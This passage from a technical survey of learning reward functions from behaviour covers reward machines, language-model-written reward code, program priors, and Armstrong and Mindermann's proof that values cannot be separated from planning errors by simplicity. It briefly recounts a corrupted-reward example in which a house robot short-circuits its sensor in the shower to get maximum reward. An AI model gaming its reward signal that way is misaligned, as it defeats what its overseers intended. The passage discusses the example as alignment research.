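| Recharge, avoiding lava and water | 3 | 1,000 episodes of 25 steps | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Deliver coffee to an office | 3 | 100 episodes of 100 steps | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| The same, with weak and strong coffee | 4 | 300 episodes of 100 steps | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The agents trained on the inferred machines beat the experts in the coffee tasks because the simulated experts acted noisily and the agents didn't. Topper and colleagues judged the 2017 method for logical rules too slow to use as a comparison, because it has to check every pair of rules to see whether either implies the other. That was manageable for 930 rules but would take weeks or months for millions of machines.

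The number of nodes is fixed, so this prior can't be used to decide whether a better fit justifies an extra node. Topper and colleagues also manually exclude the machine that never gives any reward, although it has the highest prior probability.

### The smallest machine that explains a policy

In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) let the evidence determine the number of nodes. They assume the learner knows the environment, the label of each state, and the expert's exact action probabilities in every state after every possible sequence of labels up to some length.

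The main constraint on the search is that two histories must lead to different nodes if the commuter behaves differently after them under the same conditions. Suppose that on dry mornings the commuter takes the scenic route 90% of the time after a short day and 10% of the time after a scenic one. The commuter's memory must then differ between the two cases. Shehab and colleagues encode all such pairs of histories as a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem, a set of logical conditions on yes-or-no variables. Each variable represents whether a particular arrow leads to a particular node. A solver tries one node, then two, and so on, until it finds the smallest number that satisfies the conditions. A standard method then finds rewards for the arrows.

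Here the preferred machine is always the one with the fewest nodes among those that fit perfectly. An Occam prior could instead favor a slightly larger machine if it fitted much better.

Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length S × u² are enough to reveal any conflict between the true machine and the learned one, where S is the number of states in the environment and each machine has at most u nodes. When the two machines run side by side, each situation consists of a state and two nodes, so there are at most S × u² situations. A longer history must visit some situation twice, and cutting out the loop between the visits leads to the same end point. For a robot that patrols four rooms on a 16-cell grid, the bound is 256 steps, but histories of length 6 turned out to be enough. The solver found six solutions in 0.81 seconds, all of them the true machine with its nodes renamed.

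The last example is less reassuring. A robot stacks blocks, and if it makes two arrangements in the right order, it receives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through a forbidden arrangement, it receives 0.2 immediately and nothing afterwards. Its later actions don't affect its reward in either case, so it acts at random. The true machine has four nodes, but more than 1,000 four-node machines fit the behaviour. A three-node machine also fits, using one final node for both permanent success and permanent failure where the true machine has two. It can still predict the robot's choices, because the arrow into that node can give a higher reward after success than after failure. The two outcomes can share a node because the robot behaves the same way after both. In this case, choosing the smallest machine removed a distinction that greatly affected the robot's reward.

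The method also depends on exact probabilities. If a learner estimated them by counting, almost no two histories would give identical frequencies, so applying the constraint literally would require a new node for nearly every history. The 2025 paper leaves this problem to later work.

### Learning the labels too

A reward machine is defined over a set of labels, and a missing label can change which reward function is selected. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) drop the assumption that the labels are given. The solver determines which grid cells share a label while it builds the machine.

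In one test, a simulated robot carried goods between a pick-up point and a drop-off point while avoiding four dangerous cells. From the robot's behaviour after histories of length 9, the method recovered the machine, gave separate labels to the pick-up, drop-off and dangerous cells, and grouped all the other cells together. The labels have no names, so someone has to look at the grid to see which one means "danger".

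Without labels, the number of histories grows very quickly. In the patrol task, histories of length 9 gave 414 million conflicting pairs, taking up 24.8 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues therefore let the learner choose its questions. The learner looks for a pair of histories that lead to the same node in half of the machines that still fit and to different nodes in the other half. It then asks how the expert would act after each history. If the expert would act differently, the machines that lead both histories to the same node are wrong, which eliminates about half of the collection. Matching behaviour eliminates nothing, since two different nodes can produce the same behaviour.

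The patrol test started with 1,152 candidates and allowed 250 questions for each extra step of history. By length 13, the method had found the correct machine in 96.6% of 30 trials. It used 0.15 gigabytes for the conflicting pairs and took about half as long as the exhaustive method. Randomly chosen questions left an average of 378 candidates. A simulated expert can give its exact probabilities after a particular 13-step history, but a human commuter could not.

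### Rewards written by a language model

Ordinary code can refer to anything a computer can work out from the state, so it can express far more than a small automaton. The price is that no solver can go through all the possibilities. In GRACE, which stands for "Generating Rewards As CodE", a language model proposes the candidates. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, describe the procedure:

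1. The language model sees some expert demonstrations and some random behaviour, and writes several Python functions that take a state and return a number.
2. The system scores each function by how well it gives high values to the expert's states and low values to the others.
3. It picks functions, preferring those with high scores, and shows the language model their code along with states that they valued wrongly. The language model writes a revised version.
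4. The best functions survive to the next round. If necessary, the system trains an agent on the best one and adds the agent's behaviour to the negative examples.

The score has no term for length, so any preference for short programs comes from the language model. That preference can't be very strong, because the published reward for setting a timer on a phone is about 220 lines long.

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on 20 levels of BabyAI, a set of grid mazes with instructions such as "go to the red ball". GRACE received 8 demonstrations per level from a program that solves the mazes optimally. The comparison method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a neural network to recognise expert behaviour, received 2,000. The table gives the success rates of agents trained on each method's reward with the same learning algorithm.

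| Level | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open a door in a given place | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Sort two balls by colour | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All tasks together | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

In the third row, GRACE's reward trained a better agent than the true reward did, so these figures don't directly measure how accurate a reward is. GRACE's reward probably did better because it is also given for progress, while the true reward is given only at the end. The extra rewards help with training but are not part of the goal.

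The results were closer on four simulated walking and running tasks. For the four-legged Ant, agents averaged 6,239 points with the true reward, 6,085 with GRACE's better version and 5,521 with GAIL on 200 demonstrations. For the Humanoid, GAIL scored 6,521 and GRACE 5,921. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model had trouble with the long lists of numbers describing the Humanoid's state.

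The third test used recordings of people operating the Clock app on Android phones, with 12 demonstrations of setting a timer and 8 of each of two stopwatch tasks. GRACE's rewards perfectly separated the demonstrations from the negative examples. However, the negative examples came from other apps, so a function that only recognised the Clock app could also have done well. The published function instead extracts the requested time from the user's instruction and compares it with the digits on the screen. GRACE had to learn how to check whether a request had been carried out, but the instruction already stated what the person wanted.

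That function also gives a reward of 0.2 for having the Timer tab open and up to 0.7 for correct leading digits. Nobody wants the Timer tab open for its own sake. Like the commuter's 9 units for the north exit, these rewards could mislead an agent in another environment. If a new version of the app let people set timers by voice, an agent with this reward function might still open the tab first.

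Code is easier to inspect than a neural network, but its comments can be wrong. In the published reward for Hopper, a one-legged robot, a comment describes a bonus for negative values of two measurements, but the code below it penalizes negative and positive values equally. Sapora and colleagues report other mistakes. For the two-door task, GRACE often produced a reward that ignored the order of the doors, and for the sorting task it sometimes rewarded picking up the balls and dropping them anywhere. They say that adding a suitable negative example easily corrects such errors, but someone has to notice the errors first.

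A program search can explicitly penalize complexity. Memery and Subr (2026), in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, evolve programs that detect events such as collisions in physics simulations, and subtract penalties for length and running time from each program's score. Their system then uses these detectors to write reward programs for goals described in ordinary language, rather than inferring the goals from behaviour.

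### Games that people invented

In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to make up their own goals, whereas the people in the phone recordings were carrying out set tasks. Participants explored a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and proposed single-player games, such as throwing balls into a bin, with a scoring system for each. The researchers translated 98 games by hand into programs in a small formal language based on one for automated planning. Each program describes how to play and score the game, so it can compute a score from a record of someone's actions.

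The games provide rare evidence about which concepts should have short descriptions in a language for human goals. Davidson and colleagues counted 126 different structures in them, such as "the agent holds an object", ignoring which particular objects were mentioned. The five most common structures made up 47.5% of all occurrences, while 63 appeared only once. If every structure had a code of the same length, each would need 7 bits. An efficient code based on these frequencies would use about 3.4 bits for each of the top five and about 9 for each structure that appeared once. A designer could use such counts to set code lengths in a language for reward functions, instead of guessing that "dry" should be short and "drainy" long.

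Davidson and colleagues also learned a preference over whole programs. Their fitness score is a weighted sum of 89 features, including the program's size and depth, whether any part is redundant, and how well its parts relate to each other. They chose the weights so that real games would score higher than randomly corrupted versions. The data therefore determine how much program size matters.

An evolutionary search then used this score to produce 2,000 new games of many types. In a second study, 100 people gave 892 evaluations of real and generated games without knowing which were which. Generated games of the same type as some real game got ratings statistically indistinguishable from those of real games on all seven questions. Participants found generated games of new types less human-like, harder to understand and less fun. Games with higher fitness scores tended to get higher ratings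 for fun and human-likeness, which suggests that the score captures something about the goals people like to set themselves, at least for games in a bedroom.

This system generates goals rather than inferring them from behaviour, but its fitness score could be the basis for a prior in a system that infers them.

### Language models as priors over programs

A language model's probabilities for pieces of code can serve as a prior in which familiar operations have short descriptions. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, November 2026) uses such a prior to infer which program a person has in mind. The typical user knows how a column of names in a spreadsheet should look but can't write the code to reformat it.

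The learner gets a few examples of inputs with correct outputs. It samples Python programs that fit them from a language model and runs these on a fixed set of test inputs. It groups programs that agree on every test input. The learner chooses the input whose correct output should reduce its uncertainty most, asks the user for that output, and discards every program that gives a different one. It stops when a single group has more than half of the remaining probability. Every run has a time limit, as in the time-bounded complexity K^t, and a program that exceeds it outputs an error.

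Chan and Cotterell prove that the number of questions depends on the description length. Suppose that the correct group has a prior probability p of at most ½, and that every answer supplies at least γ bits of information. The learner then stops after at most

(1/γ) × log₂(1/(2p)) + 1

questions, with the first term rounded down. If the correct group has a description length of 20 bits and every answer supplies one bit, 20 questions are enough. The learner may stop at the wrong group, however. This happens exactly when some group with a higher prior probability is consistent with all the answers.

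They tested the method on CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 Python functions, using six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and at most 30 examples per function. In the baseline, the same models chose their own questions and when to stop. With ten examples at the start, the new method raised accuracy for five of the six models. Olmo3-7B went from 11.3% to 33.2%, and Qwen2.5-32B, the best of them, from 29.9% to 41.5%. Ministral-8B fell from 26.4% to 22.6%. All six models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models could do.

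The prior was also overconfident. For every model, the group with the highest prior probability was correct much less often than that probability implied. A learner with this prior stops asking questions too early. Chan and Cotterell point out that the benchmark's functions may differ from the programs that people would find plausible, so the prior might be better calibrated for those programs. Using it for value learning would require testing its calibration on goals that people actually have.

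The questions would have to change too. A spreadsheet user can say what the output should be, but the commuter can't say what number their reward function assigns to a particular morning. The commuter can compare two mornings, but will sometimes answer carelessly, and in Chan and Cotterell's algorithm one careless answer eliminates the correct program. Chan and Cotterell leave noisy users to future work, and the noisy choice model would be an obvious way to include them.

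### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Wan and Mei (2025) argue in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* that training a language model approximates the Solomonoff prior M, and that the model's predictions approximate those of M. If they are right, a language model might be a practical substitute for the ideal simplicity prior.

Their argument starts from the fact that a good predictor is also a good compressor. For any text x, they construct a program that contains a compressed version of x, the number of steps needed to decompress it, and a random seed. The program uses the language model to restore x and then continues it. They build the model's weights into the universal machine, so the weights don't add to the program's length. Summing 2^(−length) over all seeds gives a quantity they call M̄(x).

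The proven inequality M̄(x) ≤ M(x) is correct but weak, because M adds up the weights of all programs that produce x, and M̄ includes only some of them. The same inequality would hold for an untrained model.

Wan and Mei do not prove that M̄ approximates M. Lower training loss makes the compressed text shorter and so increases M̄, but they give no limit on how far below M it remains. Their formula suggests that on long texts the ratio of M to M̄ grows about fourfold with every token (a word or part of a word). By their estimate, each new token multiplies M̄ by only about a quarter of the probability that the language model gave it, while dominance ensures that M never falls below a fixed fraction of the language model's probability for the whole text. Wan and Mei remove the factor of a quarter by rescaling the predictions to add up to 1. This gives back the language model's own predictions,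 so they have shown that the rescaled M̄ matches the language model it was built from.

Building the weights into the machine raises the same problem as Müller's machine with a million random bits. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up 112 billion bits. The invariance theorem still applies, but its constant could be about that large, and no record of one person's behaviour is long enough to make such a constant unimportant.

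The experiments compare ways of choosing ten examples to show a language model before it classifies text messages, emotions or news stories. Examples that the model had found difficult led to higher accuracy than easy ones in all 12 comparisons, by 0.1 to 13.5 percentage points. This result is useful, but it is little evidence for this particular theory, because one would expect difficult examples to be more informative under many theories of learning.

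To apply to values, the argument would need either a bound on the difference from M that is small for short records, or an independent reason to accept a trained language model as the reference machine. It would also have to be about reward functions, because even M only predicts behaviour.

### Whose goals the experiments test

None of these experiments infers an unknown human value from behaviour.

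| Work | Source of the evidence | Standard for judging the result |
|---|---|---|
| Topper and colleagues | Simulated noisy experts | Reward machines with known rewards |
| Shehab and colleagues (2025 and 2026) | Policies computed from a known machine | The same machine |
| Sapora and colleagues | Programs in the mazes, people on the phones | Success at the set task |
| Davidson and colleagues | Games that people invented and described | Ratings by other people |
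| Chan and Cotterell | Outputs of benchmark functions | The same functions |

Known rewards are a sensible place to start because researchers can check the answer. Two of the experiments come closer to real values. The phone recordings capture human behaviour, but the goals were assigned. In the games, people chose their own goals but described them in words. In a stronger test, people would privately choose a goal and act on it, and researchers would infer the goal from their actions before comparing it with what they say they wanted. Some suitable data may already exist, since Davidson and colleagues also recorded everything their participants did in the bedroom.

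Such a test would still depend on an assumption about how people turn goals into actions. Topper and colleagues fix β at 50, and Shehab and colleagues assume an optimal agent with a known bonus for randomness. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues assume only that the demonstrator does at least as well as chance, but their formula counts every violation of the rule as a failure to carry it out. In each case the researchers chose the planner and searched for a simple description only of the goal.

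## Why description length does not separate values from planning errors

Researchers who fix the planner in advance depend on having chosen the right one. The noisy choice model treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. Suppose the commuter takes the scenic route every Monday because they forget that school traffic blocks it, and arrives late and annoyed each time. A learner that assumes noisy choice will treat the first such Monday as a random mistake. After ten, it will infer that the commuter likes the scenic route on Mondays despite the traffic.

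Armstrong and Mindermann showed at NeurIPS 2018 that inferring the planner and reward function together under an Occam prior is not enough to separate values from planning errors. Some useless planner–reward pairs are always among the shortest that fit the observed behavior, and reversing both the planner and the reward function in any pair barely changes its length. Later papers treat the result as settled. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites it in support of training on tasks with known rewards, and *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites it as one reason human values are hard to specify.

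### Planners and compatible pairs

A planner is a function p that takes a reward function and returns a policy. If R is what a person values, then p(R) is what that person does. Everything that lies between wanting and doing belongs to p, including foresight, forgetfulness, false beliefs and impatience. A planner–reward pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if

p(R) = π

A compatible pair is therefore any account of someone's values and mistakes that gets their behaviour exactly right.

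Armstrong and Mindermann make the learner's task as easy as they can by giving it a full description of how the environment works and of the person's policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. The policies are deterministic, but this is less restrictive than it seems, because a state can include the person's entire history and a deterministic rule can imitate randomness. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. Since the learner can already predict every action, more observation would add no information, and the only remaining task is to choose among the compatible pairs.

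Armstrong's essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gives an example of an agent whose complete program does not determine its values. The agent keeps pressing button 0 until an outsider presses a button marked X, then keeps pressing button 1 until the outsider presses X again, and so on. The program is consistent with X being coercive brain surgery on an agent that values pressing 0, a release from tiresome social obligations for an agent that values pressing 1, or a switch that changes which button the agent enjoys.

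### Every reward function fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. So behaviour alone can't exclude any reward function, only planners that don't produce π for any reward function.

Suppose there are two kinds of weather and two routes, and each of the four combinations has a reward of −1, 0 or 1. This gives 3^4 = 81 reward functions and 4 policies. A planner assigns one of the 4 policies to each of the 81 reward functions, so there are 4^81 planners. For any given reward function, exactly 4^80 planners, a quarter of the total, produce the commuter's policy. The fraction is the same whether the reward function favors the scenic route when dry and the short one in rain, favors the exact opposite,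 or is completely indifferent. A learner that starts with all planners equally probable therefore learns nothing about the reward function, even from complete knowledge of the policy.

In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of a reward function is

P(π | R) = sum of P(p) over all planners p for which p(R) = π

and this has no value until someone supplies P(p). Armstrong and Mindermann see here an instance of David Hume's point that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is without some further assumption.

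More varied evidence helped a lot with potential shaping, but it doesn't help here. A learner that knows the planner can use behaviour in one environment to draw conclusions about behaviour in another, but it can't do this if the planner could be anything. Suppose the city builds a roof over the scenic route and the commuter starts to use it in the rain. This fits a commuter who wanted to stay dry all along, but it also fits one who has never wanted anything and whose planner returns "scenic" for covered routes.

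### How much a wrong guess can cost

Armstrong and Mindermann take their estimate of the damage from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017). *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* studies agents that see only a distorted version of the reward they are supposed to maximise. In one example, a house robot gets the maximum reward reading when it stands in the shower, because this short-circuits its sensor. If any distortion is possible, the robot can't tell whether the shower reading is false, or whether the shower really is good and the reading for baking cakes is false. In the human case, the policy corresponds to the distorted reading, because the learner sees only the policy that an unknown planner produced from the reward.

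The regret of a policy is the gap between the reward it earns and the most that any policy could have earned. The theorem is that, whatever policy π an agent follows,

largest regret of π under any R ≥ ½ × largest regret of any policy under any R

The proof pairs each reward function with its reversal. Everitt and colleagues use rewards between 0 and 1, so the reversal of R is 1 − R. They reverse the distortion to match, so the agent sees the same readings and acts the same way in both cases.

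1. If the agent earns a total of G over t steps under R, it earns t − G under the reversal.
2. Let M be the most that any policy can earn under R, and m the least. The most that any policy can earn under the reversal is then t − m.
3. The agent's regret is M − G under R, and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m under the reversal.
4. These two regrets add up to M − m, whatever G is, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. The largest possible value of M − m is also the largest regret that any policy can have, which gives the theorem.

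Suppose an assistant books the commuter's route for 20 mornings. Under the weather rule, each route that fits the rule is worth 1 and any other route is worth 0. If the assistant follows the rule on k mornings, its regret is 20 − k if the rule is right and k if the reversal is right. Following the rule every day risks a regret of 20, and so does breaking it every day. The safest plan is to follow it on 10 mornings, but that guarantees a regret of 10, which is poor service for a commuter whose wishes look obvious.

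The bound concerns the worst case, however improbable. Everitt and colleagues don't find it surprising, because a signal that can be distorted in any way has no connection with the truth. No-free-lunch theorems like this one usually matter little once a simplicity prior makes the contrived cases improbable. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a simplicity prior doesn't do this here, because "the commuter wants the opposite of whatever they choose" isn't complex when measured in bits, even though it sounds contrived.

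### Three degenerate pairs

Their argument uses a greedy planner, p_g, which in each state picks the action with the highest immediate reward. It also uses the negative of a planner, which treats every reward as if its sign were reversed:

−p(R) = p(−R)

The negative of the greedy planner therefore picks the action with the lowest reward. For any policy π, let R_π be the reward function that gives 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else. With these parts, one can build three pairs that fit any policy.

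| Pair | How it produces π | What it implies about the commuter | What an assistant would do with the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored policy: (p_π, 0) | The planner returns π for every reward function, and the reward is always 0 | Wants nothing | Book any route, since all are equally good |
| Obedience: (p_g, R_π) | The greedy planner picks the only action with a reward of 1 | Never makes a mistake | Copy the commuter, including the late Mondays |
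| Double negative: (−p_g, −R_π) | The reversed planner picks the only action with a reward of −1 | Gets everything wrong | Book the other route every morning |

The double negative is compatible because −p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π. All three pairs predict every choice correctly, but they imply different levels of regret for the commuter. Regret is zero in every situation under the stored policy and the obedience pair, while the commuter loses one point at each step under the double negative.

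### Why the degenerate pairs are nearly the shortest

Running the planner in any compatible pair on its reward function produces the policy π, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of π. A few lines of code turn that description into any of the three degenerate pairs, so these can't be much longer than it. Armstrong and Mindermann make this argument precise using six basic operations.

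| Operation | Takes | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | A planner p | The pair (p, 0) |
| f₂ | A reward function R | The pair (p_g, R) |
| f₃ | A pair (p, R) | The policy p(R) |
| f₄ | A pair (p, R) | The pair (−p, −R) |
| f₅ | A policy π | The planner p_π |
| f₆ | A policy π | The reward function R_π |

Chains of these operations turn any compatible pair into a degenerate one. F₁ applies f₃, then f₅, then f₁, and gives the stored policy. F₂ applies f₃, then f₆, then f₂, and gives the obedience pair. F₃ applies F₂ and then f₄, which turns the obedience pair into the double negative. F₄ is f₄ on its own. All of these take little code in ordinary programming languages. Even the greedy planner needs only a loop over the actions, a comparison with the best reward so far and somewhere to store it.

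Not every language is ordinary, though. Someone could design one in which the digit 0 stands for the intended pair and every other pair has an enormous description, and there the result would plainly be false. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language L *c-reasonable* if none of the four chains ever adds more than c bits:

K_L(F_i(p, R)) ≤ K_L(p, R) + c for every pair (p, R) and for i = 1, 2, 3, 4

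where K_L is the length of the shortest description in L. The proof is then brief:

1. Let (p, R) be the shortest pair compatible with π, and let m be its length in bits.
2. Since p(R) = π, the chains F₁, F₂ and F₃ turn this pair into the three degenerate pairs for π.
3. Because L is c-reasonable, each of these has a length of at most m + c.
4. Each is itself compatible with π, so its length is at least m.

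The argument applies to every person. If the shortest description of somebody's behaviour takes 10,000,000 bits and c is 200, then all three useless pairs take between 10,000,000 and 10,000,200 bits.

Applying F₁ to the intended pair produces a planner that ignores the reward function it receives and runs the intended planner on the intended reward function, both of which are now part of its own code. That code still contains the full account of the person's values, but a learner that looks for them in the reward function finds zero. Armstrong describes this as complexity shifting between the planner and the reward, without any increase in the complexity of the pair.

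The result depends heavily on the definition of a reasonable language, but the definition doesn't simply assume the conclusion. On a universal machine each chain is a program of some fixed length, so by the reasoning behind the invariance theorem every universal machine is c-reasonable for some c. Armstrong and Mindermann leave it to intuition how large a c still counts as reasonable. A restricted language may have no finite c. For example, a language whose only planner is the noisy chooser can't express a stored policy. But the designer of such a language has already decided, on grounds other than brevity, how people turn values into actions.

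A more serious gap is that two hundred bits, though a small share of ten million, is a factor of 2^200 under an Occam prior. If the intended pair were the shortest, it could still be far more probable than the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the intended pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, but this is a conjecture they have not proved.

### Reversing the values and the planner together

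The result about negation doesn't depend on that conjecture. For any pair,

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

so (−p, −R) is compatible with exactly the same policy as (p, R). In a c-reasonable language it is at most c bits longer. Reversing it again gives back (p, R), which is therefore at most c bits longer than (−p, −R). The two lengths can't differ by more than c in either direction. This holds for the intended pair too, wherever it stands in the ranking, so even a proof that the intended pair is very short would leave its mirror image close behind.

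In the noisy choice model, a commuter who usually picks the better route chooses each route with probability proportional to exp(βR), and one who usually picks the worse route chooses with probability proportional to exp(−βR). Replacing R with −R in the second formula gives exp(βR), because the two minus signs cancel. A commuter who usually picks the better route under the weather rule therefore has the same probability of making any given choice on any morning as one who usually picks the worse route under the reversed rule.

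Suppose the language takes 10 bits to state the weather rule, 6 to state "usually picks the better route" and 1 for each minus sign. As before, the commuter takes the less expected route on 10% of mornings, and the record contains one exception in twenty.

| Mornings | Exceptions | Detail (bits) | Total, better route with R | Total, worse route with −R | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 6.2 | 22.2 | 24.2 | 4 to 1 |
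| 200 | 10 | 62.1 | 78.1 | 80.1 | 4 to 1 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 621.0 | 637.0 | 639.0 | 4 to 1 |

Each additional morning of observation adds the same number of bits to both messages, so the difference stays at 2 bits and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

If these were the only two candidates, odds of 4 to 1 would give any booking an expected value of 0.8R − 0.2R = 0.6R, so an assistant would rank the routes correctly and book the right ones. But it would always assign a one-in-five chance to the possibility that it was spoiling every morning. The correct pair is also favoured only because of the choice of language. In a language built around costs, the shorter planner might be the one that picks the lower number. The intended pair would then contain both minus signs, the odds would be 4 to 1 in favour of the reversed values, and the assistant would book the wrong route every day. If the two pairs had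 equal lengths, every booking would have an expected value of zero.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a short essay about the theorem, compares this with a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. Physicists can ignore the rival because both theories make the same predictions, but a system that acts on a person's values can't ignore the reversed pair, because it calls for the opposite actions. A reader of the essay offers a less artificial example. Perhaps people don't really want their morning coffee and drink it only because of some limitation or mistake. Or perhaps people really want heroin, as the behaviour of those who try it suggests, and everyone else is making a mistake by not trying it. With a suitable planner, each account fits what people do.

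Behavior can rule out a reward function only if we assume something about how people plan. One of Armstrong's readers argues that a single observation is enough to show that people don't want the worse option. Someone holding a kitchen knife could make a sandwich or stab themselves, and if they make the sandwich, any reward function that prefers stabbing has failed the test. This conclusion assumes that people mostly do what they want. If people mostly did the opposite, we would expect someone who wanted to stab themselves to make a sandwich. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of belief about planners a normative assumption, and no amount of observed behavior can support it.

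### The same gap in people's answers

Asking people what they prefer doesn't automatically solve the problem, since an answer is also a piece of behaviour. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analyses pairwise comparisons with a formula that adds two unknowns to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds of choosing A over B = η + βΔ

Δ is the difference in reward on careful reflection. The nonnegative multiplier β measures how much attention the person gives that difference. The default η covers everything else that pushes the answer one way, such as a habit of ticking the first box.

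Suppose the commuter chooses the scenic route over the short one in 90% of such questions, which gives log-odds of about 2.2. One explanation is a preference for the scenic route with Δ = 2.2, full attention (β = 1) and no default (η = 0). Another is a preference for the short route with Δ = −1, the same attention and a strong default (η = 3.2) towards whatever comes first on the form. Every value of Δ fits if η is adjusted to match. Xing proves this for any finite set of comparisons and concludes that neither a prior over rewards by itself nor any number of further answers of the same kind can recover the true reward.

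If one assumes that there are no defaults, the direction of the preference is settled, because the condition that β isn't negative rules out people who reliably choose what they like less. The strength of the preference remains undetermined, as it does under noisy choice when β is unknown. This matters in practice. When Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so that the true differences were known, the estimates of β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70.

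### Charging for running time

In an introductory note to Armstrong's essay, republished in a series on value learning, Rohin Shah cautions that the proof covers only Kolmogorov complexity and merely suggests that other complexity penalties would fail too. The most promising of these is a penalty on running time. One reader suspects that a perfectly rational planner, with every human bias turned into a goal, would be slow to compute. The obedience pair does look wasteful, because the greedy planner finds the best action by evaluating R_π for every action, and each evaluation runs the whole policy again.

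In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann therefore extend two time-bounded measures to pairs:

Kt(p, R) = smallest value of [length of planner program + length of reward program + log₂(running time)]

KT(p, R) = smallest value of [length of planner program + length of reward program + running time]

The running time is how long the planner program takes when it runs with the reward program. Kt extends Levin's measure, and KT is far stricter because each step adds a bit. In *Power from Random Strings*, Allender, Buhrman and colleagues (2005) make such a measure workable for strings by requiring a program only to identify any one symbol on request, so it can run for fewer steps than the string has symbols. This suits policies well, since a person also responds to one situation at a time.

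Suppose that the policy takes a million steps to compute and the person has 1,000 possible actions. The obedience pair runs the policy 1,000 times, which adds only log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, under Kt but almost a billion under KT. The stored policy's planner does not use the reward function, so it takes hardly longer than the policy itself. Any compatible pair is in effect a program for the policy, with about the same length and running time as the pair, and the stored policy can always use that program. The stored policy therefore remains close to the minimum under both measures.

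To save the obedience pair, Armstrong and Mindermann wrap both of its programs in a little extra code:

1. The wrapper W turns a program for π into a program for R_π. Given a state and an action, W(π) runs the policy program on the state and returns 1 if the result is that action, and 0 otherwise.
2. A second wrapper, W′, goes around the greedy planner. When W′ receives a reward program, it checks whether the program has the exact form W(something).
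3. If so, W′ extracts the policy program, runs it once and returns the result. If not, it hands the reward program to the ordinary greedy planner.

The wrapped planner is a different program from the greedy planner, but it chooses the same actions for every reward function. With R_π, it runs the policy once instead of 1,000 times. The two wrappers are short, and a similar pair works for the double negative.

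This trick requires the extra assumption that the planner receives the source code of a program that computes the rewards, so that it can recognise the program's form. In the original definition, a planner receives a reward function and can only query the reward for a given action. A planner that reads source code is an odd model of a human mind, and someone could reasonably refuse to count what it does as planning. Refusing would remove the obedience pair and the double negative under KT, but it would not affect the stored policy.

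Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch this proof, and they apply it to the degenerate pairs, not to the reversal of the intended pair. The reversal is easy to handle under Kt: if the two sign changes at most double the running time, they add at most one bit beyond their own length. Under KT they could add more bits, because each reward evaluation takes a few extra steps, although a planner that reads source code could cancel the signs before it starts. KT also depends more on the choice of machine. Allender and colleagues show that changing the universal machine alters Kt by a logarithmic term but can multiply KT by a factor that grows with KT. A bound of "within c bits" therefore means less under KT than under the other measures.

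### Why better computation would not help

These failures would persist even if a program could compute Kolmogorov complexity, so time limits and restricted languages are not a cure. The proofs use only a limit on how many bits a few simple operations can add, never the value of K for any pair. The stored policy also remains near the minimum under Kt, which is computable. A learner with an oracle for the exact complexity of every pair could find the shortest compatible pair, but the three degenerate pairs would still be within c bits of it. In the commuter's table, every length is known, yet the odds are exactly the same after 2,000 mornings as after 20.

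### Limiting only the planner or only the reward

Giving the lengths of the reward function and the planner different weights only changes which of the two encodes the policy. Human values may be simple and human biases complicated, which would be a reason to minimise the length of the reward function alone. But the simplest reward function is zero everywhere, and it fits all behaviour when paired with a planner that stores the policy. If the learner minimises the planner's length instead, it can choose the greedy planner, which is about as simple as planners get, and R_π encodes everything else.

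Some people have suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward function should have similar complexity. This requirement excludes all three degenerate pairs, since each puts nearly all the complexity into one half, but it admits mixtures of them. A learner could divide the commuter's mornings by weather, using the stored policy with zero reward when it rains and the greedy planner with R_π when it is dry. Under this description, the commuter wants nothing on wet days and makes no mistakes on dry ones. Dividing the mornings differently can split the complexity between planner and reward in almost any proportion. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that such a mixture may not be the shortest pair that meets the requirement, but they see no reason to think a reasonable pair would be shorter. They add that most such proposals they have heard come from a wish to get around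 the theorem, not from a principled view of what planners and rewards are like.

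## Whether the intended account of a person is also the shortest

The theorem about degenerate pairs shows that three useless accounts of a person are within c bits of the shortest account that fits the person's behaviour. It does not establish how long the intended pair is, the one that people would accept as fair. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this pair is much longer than the minimum in any reasonable language. If they are right, an Occam prior gives it very little weight. If it is instead the shortest of all, the prior favours it over every degenerate pair, and the theorem is much less worrying.

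### Three reasons to expect a long description

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their arguments for the conjecture as mostly qualitative, because anyone who could formally define a reasonable pair would probably have solved the problem already.

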